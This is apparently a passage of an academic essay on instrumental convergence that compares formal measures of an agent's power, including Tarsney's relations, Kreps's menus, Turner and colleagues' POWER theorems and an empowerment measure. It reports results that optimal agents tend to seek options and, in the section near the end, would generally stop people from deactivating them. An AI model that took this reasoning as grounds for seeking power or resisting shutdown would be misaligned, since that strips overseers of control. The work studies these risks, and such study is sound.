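Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down ranks higher. But every agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference, so the extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway. By symmetry, agents are equally likely to go up or down.

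Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of the larger set, and it is strictly convergent. As before, a random agent is equally likely to prefer the original set or its copy. Any agent that prefers the copy chooses the larger set, which contains it. Agents that prefer the original by a small enough margin also choose the larger set, because it offers them something better than the copy, and the improvement exceeds that margin. Regularity gives these agents a positive probability, so a random agent chooses the larger set with probability greater than one half.

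In an appendix, Tarsney uses an example with four outcomes to show that the relation isn't absolutely convergent. One position offers a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, and the other gives outcomes 3 and 4 a probability of 1/2 each. Relabelling puts the second position's lottery at the midpoint of the line from outcome 1 to outcome 2. That midpoint is inside the line, but a line has no interior within the three-dimensional space of lotteries over four outcomes. The example therefore uses only the relative interior, while the definition and the proofs require the full interior.

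The strict result would be false if it used the relative interior. Changing the first lower lottery to (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) in the counterexample with the upper and lower branches puts the copy of the upper lottery strictly between the two lower ones. But agents that prefer outcome 1 still choose the upper branch, and agents that prefer outcome 2 still choose the lower one.

Tarsney is nevertheless right that the relation is not absolutely convergent, as an example with a full interior shows. Suppose one position gives the lottery (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the other offers a choice of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). These three lotteries form a small triangle centred on (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which is the single lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. An agent that wants only outcome 1 still chooses the single lottery, because it gives that outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other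 position gives it at most 0.3.

### The two forks

| Relation | Grade | Reversible fork | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | strict | waiting ranks higher | no ranking |
| Interiority | absolute | no ranking | no ranking |
| Permuted inclusion | weak | waiting ranks higher | waiting ranks higher |
| Permuted interiority | strict | no ranking | no ranking |

In the reversible fork, agents that like B or C best wait, and agents that like A best are indifferent. Ignoring ties between outcomes, a random agent waits with probability 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6. Neither interiority relation applies to either fork, because committing gives A for certain, and that lottery is a corner of the triangle under any labelling.

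In the original fork, only permuted inclusion ranks the two actions, and it guarantees just that waiting is at least as likely as committing. The probability of waiting is 2/3, again ignoring ties. This guarantee is weaker than the true odds because it must also hold for awkward pairs such as the upper and lower branches.

These results still depend on what the modeller treats as an outcome. If reaching A at once and reaching it a step later count as different outcomes, waiting in the reversible fork no longer offers everything that committing does, and inclusion no longer ranks the two. Permuted inclusion, like the counting measures, also gives weight to trivial differences between options. If committing let the agent choose among a million positions for a grain of sand, the options after committing would include a relabelled copy of the hub's whole set, and committing would rank above waiting.

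The four relations rest on different assumptions about the agent's goals. The proof for inclusion uses regularity but not symmetry, and the proof for interiority assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. An observer who knows that the agent was probably trained to want A can therefore still rely on inclusion and interiority, but not on the permuted relations, which require symmetry.

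All four relations also use the probabilities of chance events, since these determine which lotteries a strategy produces. Inclusion depends on them least, because if one position differs from another only in having an extra action, its set of lotteries is at least as large whatever the probabilities are.

Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility and care only about final outcomes, and he calls the first assumption substantive. An agent might instead have an intrinsic dislike of gaining power. If that dislike were strong enough, the agent would refuse even a position that ranks higher by interiority, so no relation would be absolutely convergent. He suggests that the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

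### Why no complete ranking can work

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no relation can rank every pair and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose.

His proof compares two positions in a case with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can favour any one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

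| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Suppose that 99 per cent of the probability goes to easily pleased agents, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, and that the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over all possible utilities. This distribution is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, and the random agent almost always chooses to rule out an outcome. If the 99 per cent goes to hard-to-please agents instead, the random agent almost always chooses to favour an outcome. A complete ranking must place one position above the other or rank them equally, and each of these rankings is wrong for at least one of the two distributions.

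A numerical score has the same problem. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give to that set. Three outcomes form eight sets, counting the empty set and the full one, and across these ruling out scores about 0.69 and favouring 0.65. The score is intuitively reasonable, but it would mispredict almost every hard-to-please agent.

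The missing information is how much the agent values the middle outcome. For an agent with utilities 1, m and 0, ruling out is worth (1 + m)/2 and favouring is worth (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers ruling out exactly when m is greater than 1/3. If an observer assumes that each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the middle utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and the highest, so the agent prefers ruling out with probability 2/3. This assumption gives an exact prediction, but not knowing the agent's goal doesn't justify choosing it over other assumptions.

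### Are the results trivial?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, he writes, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related complaint about Turner and colleagues' theorems. He finds it unsurprising that agents try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and notes that an agent might do so to benefit humanity or save the whales.

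Tarsney accepts that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary but denies that they are uninteresting. He defends the results partly by pointing out that these relations cover survival and information. Unlike the power in Gallow's example, the relations don't depend on an agent's particular ends. He also points out that an agent will take some risk to reach a position that ranks higher by interiority.

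The two budgets show how large that risk can be. Suppose trying to get the larger budget leads to the agent's worst outcome with probability p. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 will try if (1 − p) × 0.6 is more than 0.4, so p must be below 1/3. An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 will try only if p is below 1/8. Inclusion doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept any risk to get the larger set of options. For example, an agent that wants A can already get it by committing, so it would accept no risk to reach the hub of the reversible fork.

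Gallow raises two further objections that bear on this reply. Choosing from a larger menu can take effort, and other people may resent an agent that has more options than they do. A tree can represent the resentment if the modeller includes other people's reactions. For example, if the partner helps only a committed agent, "A with help" is an outcome that the hub doesn't offer, so inclusion correctly stops ranking the hub higher. However, Tarsney's model can't represent the effort of choosing, because its agents deliberate without effort.

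The other objection is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent in the budget example likewise gives up once p is too high, and the relations don't determine how high p is in any real case.

Gallow's charge is strongest against inclusion, whose usefulness follows almost directly from its definition. The examples with upper and lower branches and with easily pleased agents are harder to dismiss, because they show that plausible ways of extending the idea fail, which isn't obvious from the meaning of "power". Ahmed and Salow's clock example similarly shows that Good's theorem, which also looks like a platitude, depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

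### Near-absolute power

Tarsney accepts that inclusion or interiority will rarely hold between real options, but he thinks the results become more predictive when an agent has a chance of very great power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its set of lotteries is the whole triangle, so inclusion ranks it above every position that offers less, and no agent can do better than to have it. The hub of the reversible fork is a small example of absolute power.

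Nobody is likely to have absolute power over the real world, so the argument depends on positions that come close to it. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. Inclusion doesn't rank this position above the one that lets the agent rule out an outcome, because here every outcome keeps some chance of happening. But the hard-to-please agent's chance of a good outcome is 0.98 with near-absolute power and 0.5 if it can only rule out an outcome. The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the bad outcome, but near-absolute power would lower its chance of a good outcome only from 1 to 0.99.

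Tarsney correctly reasons that expected utilities change continuously as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. He also claims that the probability of a random agent choosing one position over another changes continuously, but this probability can jump when many agents are exactly indifferent. Easily pleased agents are indifferent between absolute power and ruling out one outcome, so about half of them would choose absolute power, but none would choose power even slightly short of absolute. His practical conclusion allows for such agents, since he expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless it requires a great sacrifice or their prospects without it are already very good.

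How much this predicts about an agent's behavior depends on the world in which the agent acts. If a superhuman system had a good chance of near-absolute power, the gaps in the rankings might matter little. In a world with many strong agents, much like the present one, even the most powerful can't expect to come close to absolute power. Seeking power there also brings risks and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

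Having power in this sense also doesn't require taking it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent has reason to disempower others.

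## Averaging over possible goals

Tarsney's proof shows that symmetry doesn't provide enough information about goals for a complete ranking of positions. A modeller can add the missing information by listing possible goals, working out how well an agent with each goal could do from a position, and averaging the results.

### Choosing a menu before knowing what you will want

Kreps studied this kind of average for a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. If a diner already knew exactly what they would want, they could never strictly prefer {fish, meat} to both {fish} and {meat}, because the larger menu would be worth only as much as the better dish. Kreps allowed that preference and imposed three conditions on how the person ranks menus:

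- The ranking is complete and consistent.
- A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- If adding certain items to a menu gains nothing, then adding the same items to a larger version of that menu also gains nothing.

The third condition makes sense for someone who is unsure of their future tastes. If fish adds nothing to a menu that has meat, the diner must expect never to want fish more than meat, and putting salad on the menu can't change that.

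Kreps proved that for every ranking that meets these conditions, some set of possible future tastes reproduces it through the formula

V(x) = the sum over tastes s of the largest U(b, s) among the items b in menu x,

where U(b, s) is the utility of item b to someone with taste s. In the fork, suppose the agent will have one of two tastes. A is worth 0.6 under both, B is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and C is the reverse. Then V({A}) = 1.2 and V({B, C}) = 2, so the agent waits. These are twice the expected values in the earlier case where the agent learned at the hub which of B and C was good, because learning a taste works mathematically like learning a fact.

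The formula looks like an expected value in which each taste is equally likely. But the ranking of menus doesn't determine the tastes, so they needn't be what the person expects. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider a person who ranks menus only by length, preferring longer ones. Tastes 1 to 3 below reproduce that ranking, and so do tastes 4 to 6.

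| Item | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three items are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the first three tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 with the last three. Adding the utilities also has no special meaning in Kreps's setting, because any ranking produced by combining them with another strictly increasing formula can be produced by a plain sum with different tastes.

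Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries and requiring every future taste to rank lotteries by expected utility. For example, suppose a menu offers A or a coin toss between B and C. Adding a coin toss between A and B leaves the menu's value at 5 with tastes 1 to 3. With tastes 4 to 6, it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because someone with taste 5 would choose the new coin toss. Whether the person values the extra lottery therefore shows which set of tastes is right. In general, Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of tastes is unique if it is finite, and nearly unique if it is infinite. They also show that a sum is the right formula only if the ranking of menus satisfies an independence condition, under which mixing two menus with a third in the same proportions leaves their order unchanged.

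Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected the theorem about sums, which needed a stronger continuity condition. The original condition is enough if larger menus are never worse, which is the case that matters for option-preservation. The original theory also covers people for whom larger menus can be worse, perhaps because they fear temptation or gain a strategic advantage from commitment. Some tastes then have a negative weight in the sum.

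Nehring (1999) also studied menus under uncertainty about future tastes, and obtained a unique set of tastes by a different restriction, which is that each taste divides the items into only two classes. A menu succeeds under a taste if it contains at least one item from the better class. This resembles Rosenhead's acceptable futures, except that the standard of acceptability is uncertain.

### Likely tastes and strong tastes

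Even when the set of tastes is unique, their probabilities are not. Suppose a person will want only B or only C, each with probability 0.5, and getting the wanted item is worth 1. Now suppose instead that they will want only B with probability 0.1, when it is worth 5, or only C with probability 0.9, when it is worth 5/9. In both cases, B and C each add 0.5 to the value of a menu that includes them, so every menu has the same value under either description, and someone who observes only choices between menus can't tell an unlikely but strong taste from a likely but mild one.

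Separating the two requires further evidence. Dekel and colleagues sketch a version in which tastes in food vary but the value of money doesn't, so money provides a common scale for the strength of each taste. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) lets the choice of menu depend on information that an observer can also see. In the formula from *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), this information changes the probability of each taste but not the utilities that go with it. If the information shifts the probabilities enough, only one way of scaling the utilities makes the probabilities add up to 1 in every case.

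Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* also uses the person's later choices from the menus. If the person correctly foresees these choices, how often they make each one reveals the probabilities. Someone who picks B from {B, C} one time in ten has a 0.1 probability of wanting B, and the amount they would pay to have B on the menu then reveals how much they want it when they do.

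These methods all rely on observing a person's choices. Someone predicting an agent of unknown design has no record of its choices, and so has to supply both the probabilities and the utilities.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, which gives a reward to every state. The modeller chooses a probability distribution over reward functions whose rewards lie in a finite range, and draws R from it. V*(s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the distribution.

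V*(s) is also the value of the best visit distribution available from s. The average therefore has the same form as Kreps's formula, with visit distributions as the items on the menu and reward functions as the tastes. Once the modeller draws a reward function, the agent keeps it permanently. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, which extends Kreps's approach to infinite-horizon decisions about consumption and saving, tastes instead change at random over time.

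The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and receives that reward whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state could score highly just because many reward functions reward being there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ then puts the result on the scale of a single step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10. Removing the first leaves 9, and the factor is 1/9, so the weights on the remaining visits add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the later rewards under the agent's best plan. Without the factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

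Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end such as A stays there, so its later rewards all equal R(A), which averages 1/2. From the fork's hub, the agent goes to whichever of B and C has the larger reward and stays. To find the average of that larger reward, call it M. M is below a number x only if both draws are, which has probability x × x = x². The density of M is therefore 2x, and its average is

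the integral from 0 to 1 of x × 2x dx = 2/3.

The same calculation with n independent draws gives n/(n + 1).

| Position | Outcomes the agent can choose between | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 |
| Hub of the fork | 2 | 2/3 |
| Hub of the reversible fork | 3 | 3/4 |
| A, followed by a choice of a million places for a grain of sand | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

Turner and colleagues obtain a POWER of 1/2 for a dead end, and 2/3 for a state in which the agent can either stay permanently or move permanently to a neighbour. If the neighbour always sends the agent straight back, POWER drops to about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can occupy a better neighbour only every other step.

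The last row shows that the similarity problem now lies in the choice of reward distribution. When rewards are drawn independently, how much an agent values one position of the grain carries no information about how much it values the next. If the modeller instead assumes that every agent values all the positions equally, POWER returns to 1/2. The distribution can therefore treat the grain positions as copies and the settings of a safe's lock as distinct, which a count of states can't do. But the modeller must decide which treatment is right before calculating POWER.

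The probabilities and the sizes of the rewards also interact, as they do for Kreps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 probability of wanting only A and a 0.9 probability of wanting only B. If the wanted outcome is worth 1 in either case, A has a POWER of 0.1 and the hub has 0.9. If the modeller raises A's reward to 10 for the agents that want it, no agent behaves differently and nine in ten still wait, but A's POWER rises to 1, above the hub's. An average over goals is meaningful only if the modeller has a reason for the scale of each goal's rewards. Independent uniform draws put the rewards of all states on a common scale, but that scale is also the modeller's choice.

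POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person has the power to win the lottery. They define a variant that uses whichever policy the agent would actually come up with. In their example, going left leads to a choice of two final states and going right to a choice of three, but two of the three each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 after going left and 3/4 after going right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions still has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, so the ranking is reversed.

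### Relabelled goals as votes

The ranking can also change completely if the modeller chooses another distribution. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to A and 0 to every other state, A has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the fork's hub has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues give a similar example with a terminal state. They then ask what remains true whichever distribution the modeller starts from.

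Turner and colleagues do this by relabelling, which means moving a reward function's rewards around among the states in every possible way. The resulting collection of reward functions is the orbit of the original. To compare two states, they count how many members of the orbit give each state more POWER than the other. The fork has five states: the start, the hub, A, B and C. The count is easy here because, for a single reward function R, the POWER of A is R(A) and the POWER of the hub is the larger of R(B) and R(C).

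| Rewards to distribute | Members of the orbit | More POWER at the hub | More POWER at A | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to one state, 0 to the rest | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to two states, 0 to the rest | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to one state, 1 to the rest | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Five different rewards | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

The reward functions that favor A never outnumber those that favor the hub, because each one can be paired with a different one that favors the hub. Suppose a reward function favors A, meaning that it gives A more POWER than the hub. Then R(A) is larger than both R(B) and R(C). If we swap the rewards of A and B, an agent at the hub can get the old R(A) by going to B, while an agent at A gets only the old R(B), which is smaller. The swapped reward function therefore favors the hub. Swapping again restores the original, so no two reward functions that favor A share a partner.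 Having C as well can only help the hub.

The argument also applies to distributions over reward functions, where the orbit consists of relabelled distributions. In Turner and colleagues' general version (Proposition 6.6), state X has more POWER than state Y under at least as many distributions in the orbit as the reverse if X's visit distributions include a relabelled copy of all Y's non-dominated ones. The fork's hub doesn't quite meet this condition, because every path from it spends one step at the hub and the path from A doesn't. The result still holds because the definition of POWER excludes that step.

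Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to actions. Suppose the visit distributions available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another, and certain conditions on which states the agent can reach also hold. Then the first action wins or ties both the vote on which action leads to more POWER on average and the vote on which action is more likely to be optimal. The second vote is closer to the instrumental convergence thesis, because it concerns what the agent would do.

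Waiting at the fork doesn't contain such a copy, because it reaches its final outcome a step later than committing does. Without one, committing can be better in most arrangements of the rewards. For example, the rewards 1, 0.995, 0.91, 0 and 0 can be arranged among the five states in 60 ways, and with γ = 0.9 committing is better in 32 of them and waiting in 28. If the agent instead had to pass through a corridor on its way to A, both actions would take equally long. Swapping the corridor with the hub and A with B would then turn every reward function that favoured committing into one that favoured waiting. How the agent treats delay therefore affects even a result that holds for every discount rate.

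### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the inequality holds for "most" reward functions. By their definition, this means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first state as strictly favour the second. Ties don't count for either state, so the definition is met even when one member favours the first state, none favours the second and four are tied, as in the third row of the table. It is also met when equal numbers favour each state. If the first state has a further non-dominated option, the propositions guarantee that more members strictly favour it than the second state in at least one orbit, but not in all of them. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit, and it favours neither state.

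The majorities also apply to only one pair of states at a time. Most members of the orbit may rank a first state above a second, and most may rank the second above a third, but these may be different majorities. Turner and colleagues warn that most members may not rank all three states in that order.

If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same source, relabelling the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so the state with more options has at least as much POWER and no majority count is needed. A majority count across the orbit extends the result to distributions that favour particular states, but only by including all the versions that favour other states.

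Counting each version once gives them all equal weight. If an observer drew one member of an orbit uniformly at random, the overall distribution over rewards would be symmetric in Tarsney's sense. An observer who knows that the designers trained the agent to pursue A has reason to weight the versions differently, but the count in the table's first row would still be two to one for the hub.

Turner and colleagues say that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward function, because they apply even when the original distribution contains a single known one. This is correct as a statement about counting, since the stated majority still holds in the orbit of a known reward function. But an observer who already knows the reward function learns nothing more about that agent from the count. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they count orbit members equally and that designers may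 be more likely to specify some than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The vote removes any assumption about the sizes of the rewards. The remaining assumption is that each relabelling deserves the same weight, which also underlies Tarsney's permuted relations.

### Axioms for combining goals

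Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, state their assumptions about combining goals as axioms. They want an AI system to protect people's power without knowing what those people want, so they need a measure of how much power a person has. A goal in their model is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching any state in the set. For each goal g, they calculate the person's ability C to attain it. C is 1 if the person is already there. Otherwise it is the average ability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that C is a discounted probability of success. They then impose seven conditions on the way a person's power depends on these abilities:

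- Neutrality: only the list of abilities matters, not which goal each belongs to.
- Monotonicity: power rises continuously with the ability to attain any goal.
- Independence: if a person can attain some goal equally well in two positions, that goal doesn't affect which position ranks higher.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Reliability: moving some ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
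- Delay: multiplying all abilities by the same discount leaves the ranking of positions unchanged.
- Composition: if a situation consists of two parts that don't interact, and each goal combines a goal for one part with a goal for the other, the powers in the two parts add up.

The first three conditions imply that power is some increasing function of a sum, with one term f(C) for each goal. An unreachable goal must add nothing to that sum, so f(0) = 0. The reliability condition requires f to curve upwards, so that raising an ability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than raising one from 0.1 to 0.2. The delay condition then restricts f to a power of C. A logarithm would also have preserved the ranking under a common discount, but it has no value at zero. Finally, the composition condition requires taking the logarithm of the whole sum, because the sums for the two parts multiply. Measured in bits,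 the result is

power = log₂(the sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ), with ζ greater than 1.

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits.

If each of the five states in the fork is a separate goal, ζ is 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, a person at A has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A person at the hub has already attained the goal of being there and can reach either B or C one step later, which gives log₂(1 + 2 × 0.81) ≈ 1.39 bits. A person at the hub of the reversible fork has about 1.78 bits. Unlike POWER, this measure counts the present state.

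A plain average would violate the condition on unreachable goals. At A, the average ability over the five goals is 1/5. Adding 95 goals that nobody in the fork could attain would lower the average to 1/100, although the person's situation would be the same. The sum would stay at 1. The average and the sum rank two positions the same way if both are judged by the same list of goals, since the average divides both sums by the same number. The choice between them matters when a modeller compares scores across lists of different lengths.

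The exponent ζ, however, can change the ranking. Suppose that in one position a person can attain one particular goal out of three for certain but neither of the others, while in a second position they can attain whichever of the three they choose with probability 1/2. The average abilities are 1/3 and 1/2, so a plain average ranks the second position higher. With ζ = 2, the sums of the squared probabilities are 1 and 3/4, so Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks the first higher. If each goal is equally likely, two thirds of agents that maximise their chance of success would choose the second position. The reliability condition therefore reflects a view about what kind of power is worth protecting, and using the measure to predict an agent's choice would be a mistake.

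The axioms don't fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly because of how it treats a person who faces k outcomes that are equally likely whatever they do. With ζ = 2, that person has −log₂ k bits, the negative of what someone with complete control over the outcome has.

Because C depends on how the person would behave, more options can mean less power. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who picks the option they want more often than any other single option, but makes mistakes, and is less likely to pick correctly from a longer menu. With ζ = 2 and a certain error rate, such a person would pick the right option from a menu of 19 about 53 per cent of the time, and have 2.4 bits of power. A menu of 100 would reduce this to 17 per cent and 1.5 bits. Kreps's second condition, that a larger menu is never worse, fails for this person. The model includes the difficulty of choosing,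 which Tarsney's agents never face.

Neutrality weights every goal on the list equally, so the result depends on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the measure, and that someone could manipulate it by choosing which goals to include. They suggest instead making every state a goal, so there is no separate list to choose. But the grain of sand would then add almost 20 bits if the person could place it exactly. They also suggest replacing the sum with an expected value over a prior, a probability distribution over goals that the AI system would update as it learned what people wanted. Unlikely goals would then count for less, however many variations the modeller had listed.

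## Setting the discount rate and the horizon

An average over goals measures what an agent could get from a position, but not whether the position is worth the time it takes to use. In the fork, the hub has more POWER than A at every discount rate. But an agent that waits must spend a step at the hub before reaching B or C, which an impatient agent may not find worthwhile.

### Three calculations on the fork

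Let a and h be the rewards of A and the hub, and let m be the larger of the rewards of B and C. If the agent commits, it collects a at every step after the start, which is worth aγ/(1 − γ). If it waits, it collects h once and m at every later step, which is worth γh + γ²m/(1 − γ). Multiplying both amounts by (1 − γ)/γ shows that it should wait when

(1 − γ)h + γm > a.

Suppose every reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The left side then always lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw falls below a number x in that range with probability x. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the average value of the left side. Since h averages 1/2 and m averages 2/3,

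P(wait) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

Waiting is better for more than half of all goals at any γ above 0, and for nearly two thirds when γ is close to 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters, and the hub is as likely as A to have the higher one. More generally, Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in every deterministic environment with independent, identically distributed rewards, all the available actions become equally likely to be optimal as γ approaches 0.

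This first formula makes waiting look cheap, because the hub pays as much on average as A does. If the hub pays nothing, h is 0 and the agent waits when γm > a, so

P(wait) = 2γ/3,

which passes one half only when γ is greater than 3/4. An agent with a γ of 0.5 waits in only one case in three.

The third calculation drops discounting and counts a fixed number of periods, T, after the first decision. The hub still pays nothing. Committing yields Ta and waiting yields (T − 1)m, so the agent waits when m(T − 1)/T > a, and

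P(wait) = 2(T − 1)/(3T).

This equals one half at T = 4 and rises above that to 8/15 at T = 5. The last two formulas agree whenever γ = 1 − 1/T, which gives the matching values below.

| γ, with an infinite horizon | Matching number of undiscounted periods | P(wait), hub pays like other states | P(wait), hub pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
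| 0.9 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

In every row, the agent's choice depends on how much of the total weight falls after the first period. Patience raises that share, but an infinite horizon alone does not. An agent with an infinite horizon and a γ of 0.5 usually commits, while an agent that weights just five periods equally usually waits.

Extra options can't make up for discounting either. If the agent must spend n steps without reward before choosing among k outcomes, the same reasoning gives a probability of γⁿ × k/(k + 1) that it keeps its options open. With a million outcomes, k/(k + 1) is nearly 1, but γⁿ is unchanged. Most agents then commit instead of waiting if the delay is at least 7 steps at γ = 0.9, or at least 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

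The same is true of the reversible fork. With no reward at the hub and any γ below 1, an agent that likes A best takes it at once, so it gains nothing from A also being available at the hub. The probability of waiting is again 2γ/3, which approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1, rather than the 5/6 that results from treating agents that like A best as indifferent to the delay.

It is often unclear which γ to use in a prediction. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that a value near 1 can reasonably describe the problem in finance, healthcare and games. In other applications, engineers add γ only to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates. An observer can infer little from such a value about how long the trained system would wait for a reward.

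### Results that require γ = 1

Turner and colleagues' Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every γ but require exact symmetries, which the extra step at the fork's hub is enough to break. They describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy, and prove a second group of results that apply to many more environments but only at γ = 1.

These results use long-run averages instead of discounted totals. For each state x, the recurrent state distribution of a policy is

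d(x) = the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (1 − γ) × f(x),

where f(x) is the discounted number of visits to x. It records the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. For an agent that waits and then goes to B, the quantities inside the limit are 0.1 for the start, 0.09 for the hub and 0.81 for B when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, they are 0.01, 0.0099 and 0.9801. In the limit B has all the weight. The fork therefore has three recurrent state distributions, one each for A, B and C. An agent that alternated between two states for ever would have a distribution with half the weight on each.

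The average reward of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward multiplied by d. This equals the limit, as N grows, of the total reward over the first N steps divided by N. A policy is average-optimal if it achieves the highest possible average reward from every state.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that an agent can reach from the same state. It has two conditions:

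- D contains a relabelled copy of D′, where the relabelling only swaps pairs of states.
- The distributions in D and D′ have no states in common with any other non-dominated distribution that the agent could reach.

If both conditions hold, then for most reward distributions, in the orbit-counting sense, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also contains a further non-dominated distribution, the reverse is not true for most reward distributions.

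In the fork, D consists of B and C, D′ consists of A, and the relabelling swaps A with B. Nothing else is reachable, so the theorem applies even though waiting takes a step longer. With the rewards 1, 0.995, 0.91, 0 and 0, waiting is better in 28 of the 60 arrangements at γ = 0.9 but in 40 under average reward, which reverses the earlier result.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to states in which an agent can stay permanently. If an agent can reach at least two such states, then for most reward distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in any given one of them. For example, if an agent can settle in any of 1,000 states with independent rewards, and can do nothing better than settle, each state has a one in 1,000 chance of being the best.

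Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement but discard the original score, and consider every possible reward function over the game's states. If the player goes left, a ghost catches it and the game stays forever on a screen showing the final configuration. Going elsewhere lets the player reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the original score.

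The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, not which states it passes through. In an example from Turner and colleagues, average-optimal robots tend not to stay in the middle of a room forever, but they may well cross it. An agent can never leave a terminal state, so if it tends not to end up in one, it tends not to enter it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

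The Pac-Man result describes a narrower tendency than a desire to survive. Since each "game over" screen shows a different configuration, the alternatives to dying now include dying later in another place. An average-optimal player might avoid one ghost just to reach a different screen by running into another. The result also gives no weight to the time this takes. By the earlier formula, most agents with a γ of 0.99 would accept the immediate ending if reaching the alternatives took 69 steps without reward.

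### Discount rates just below 1

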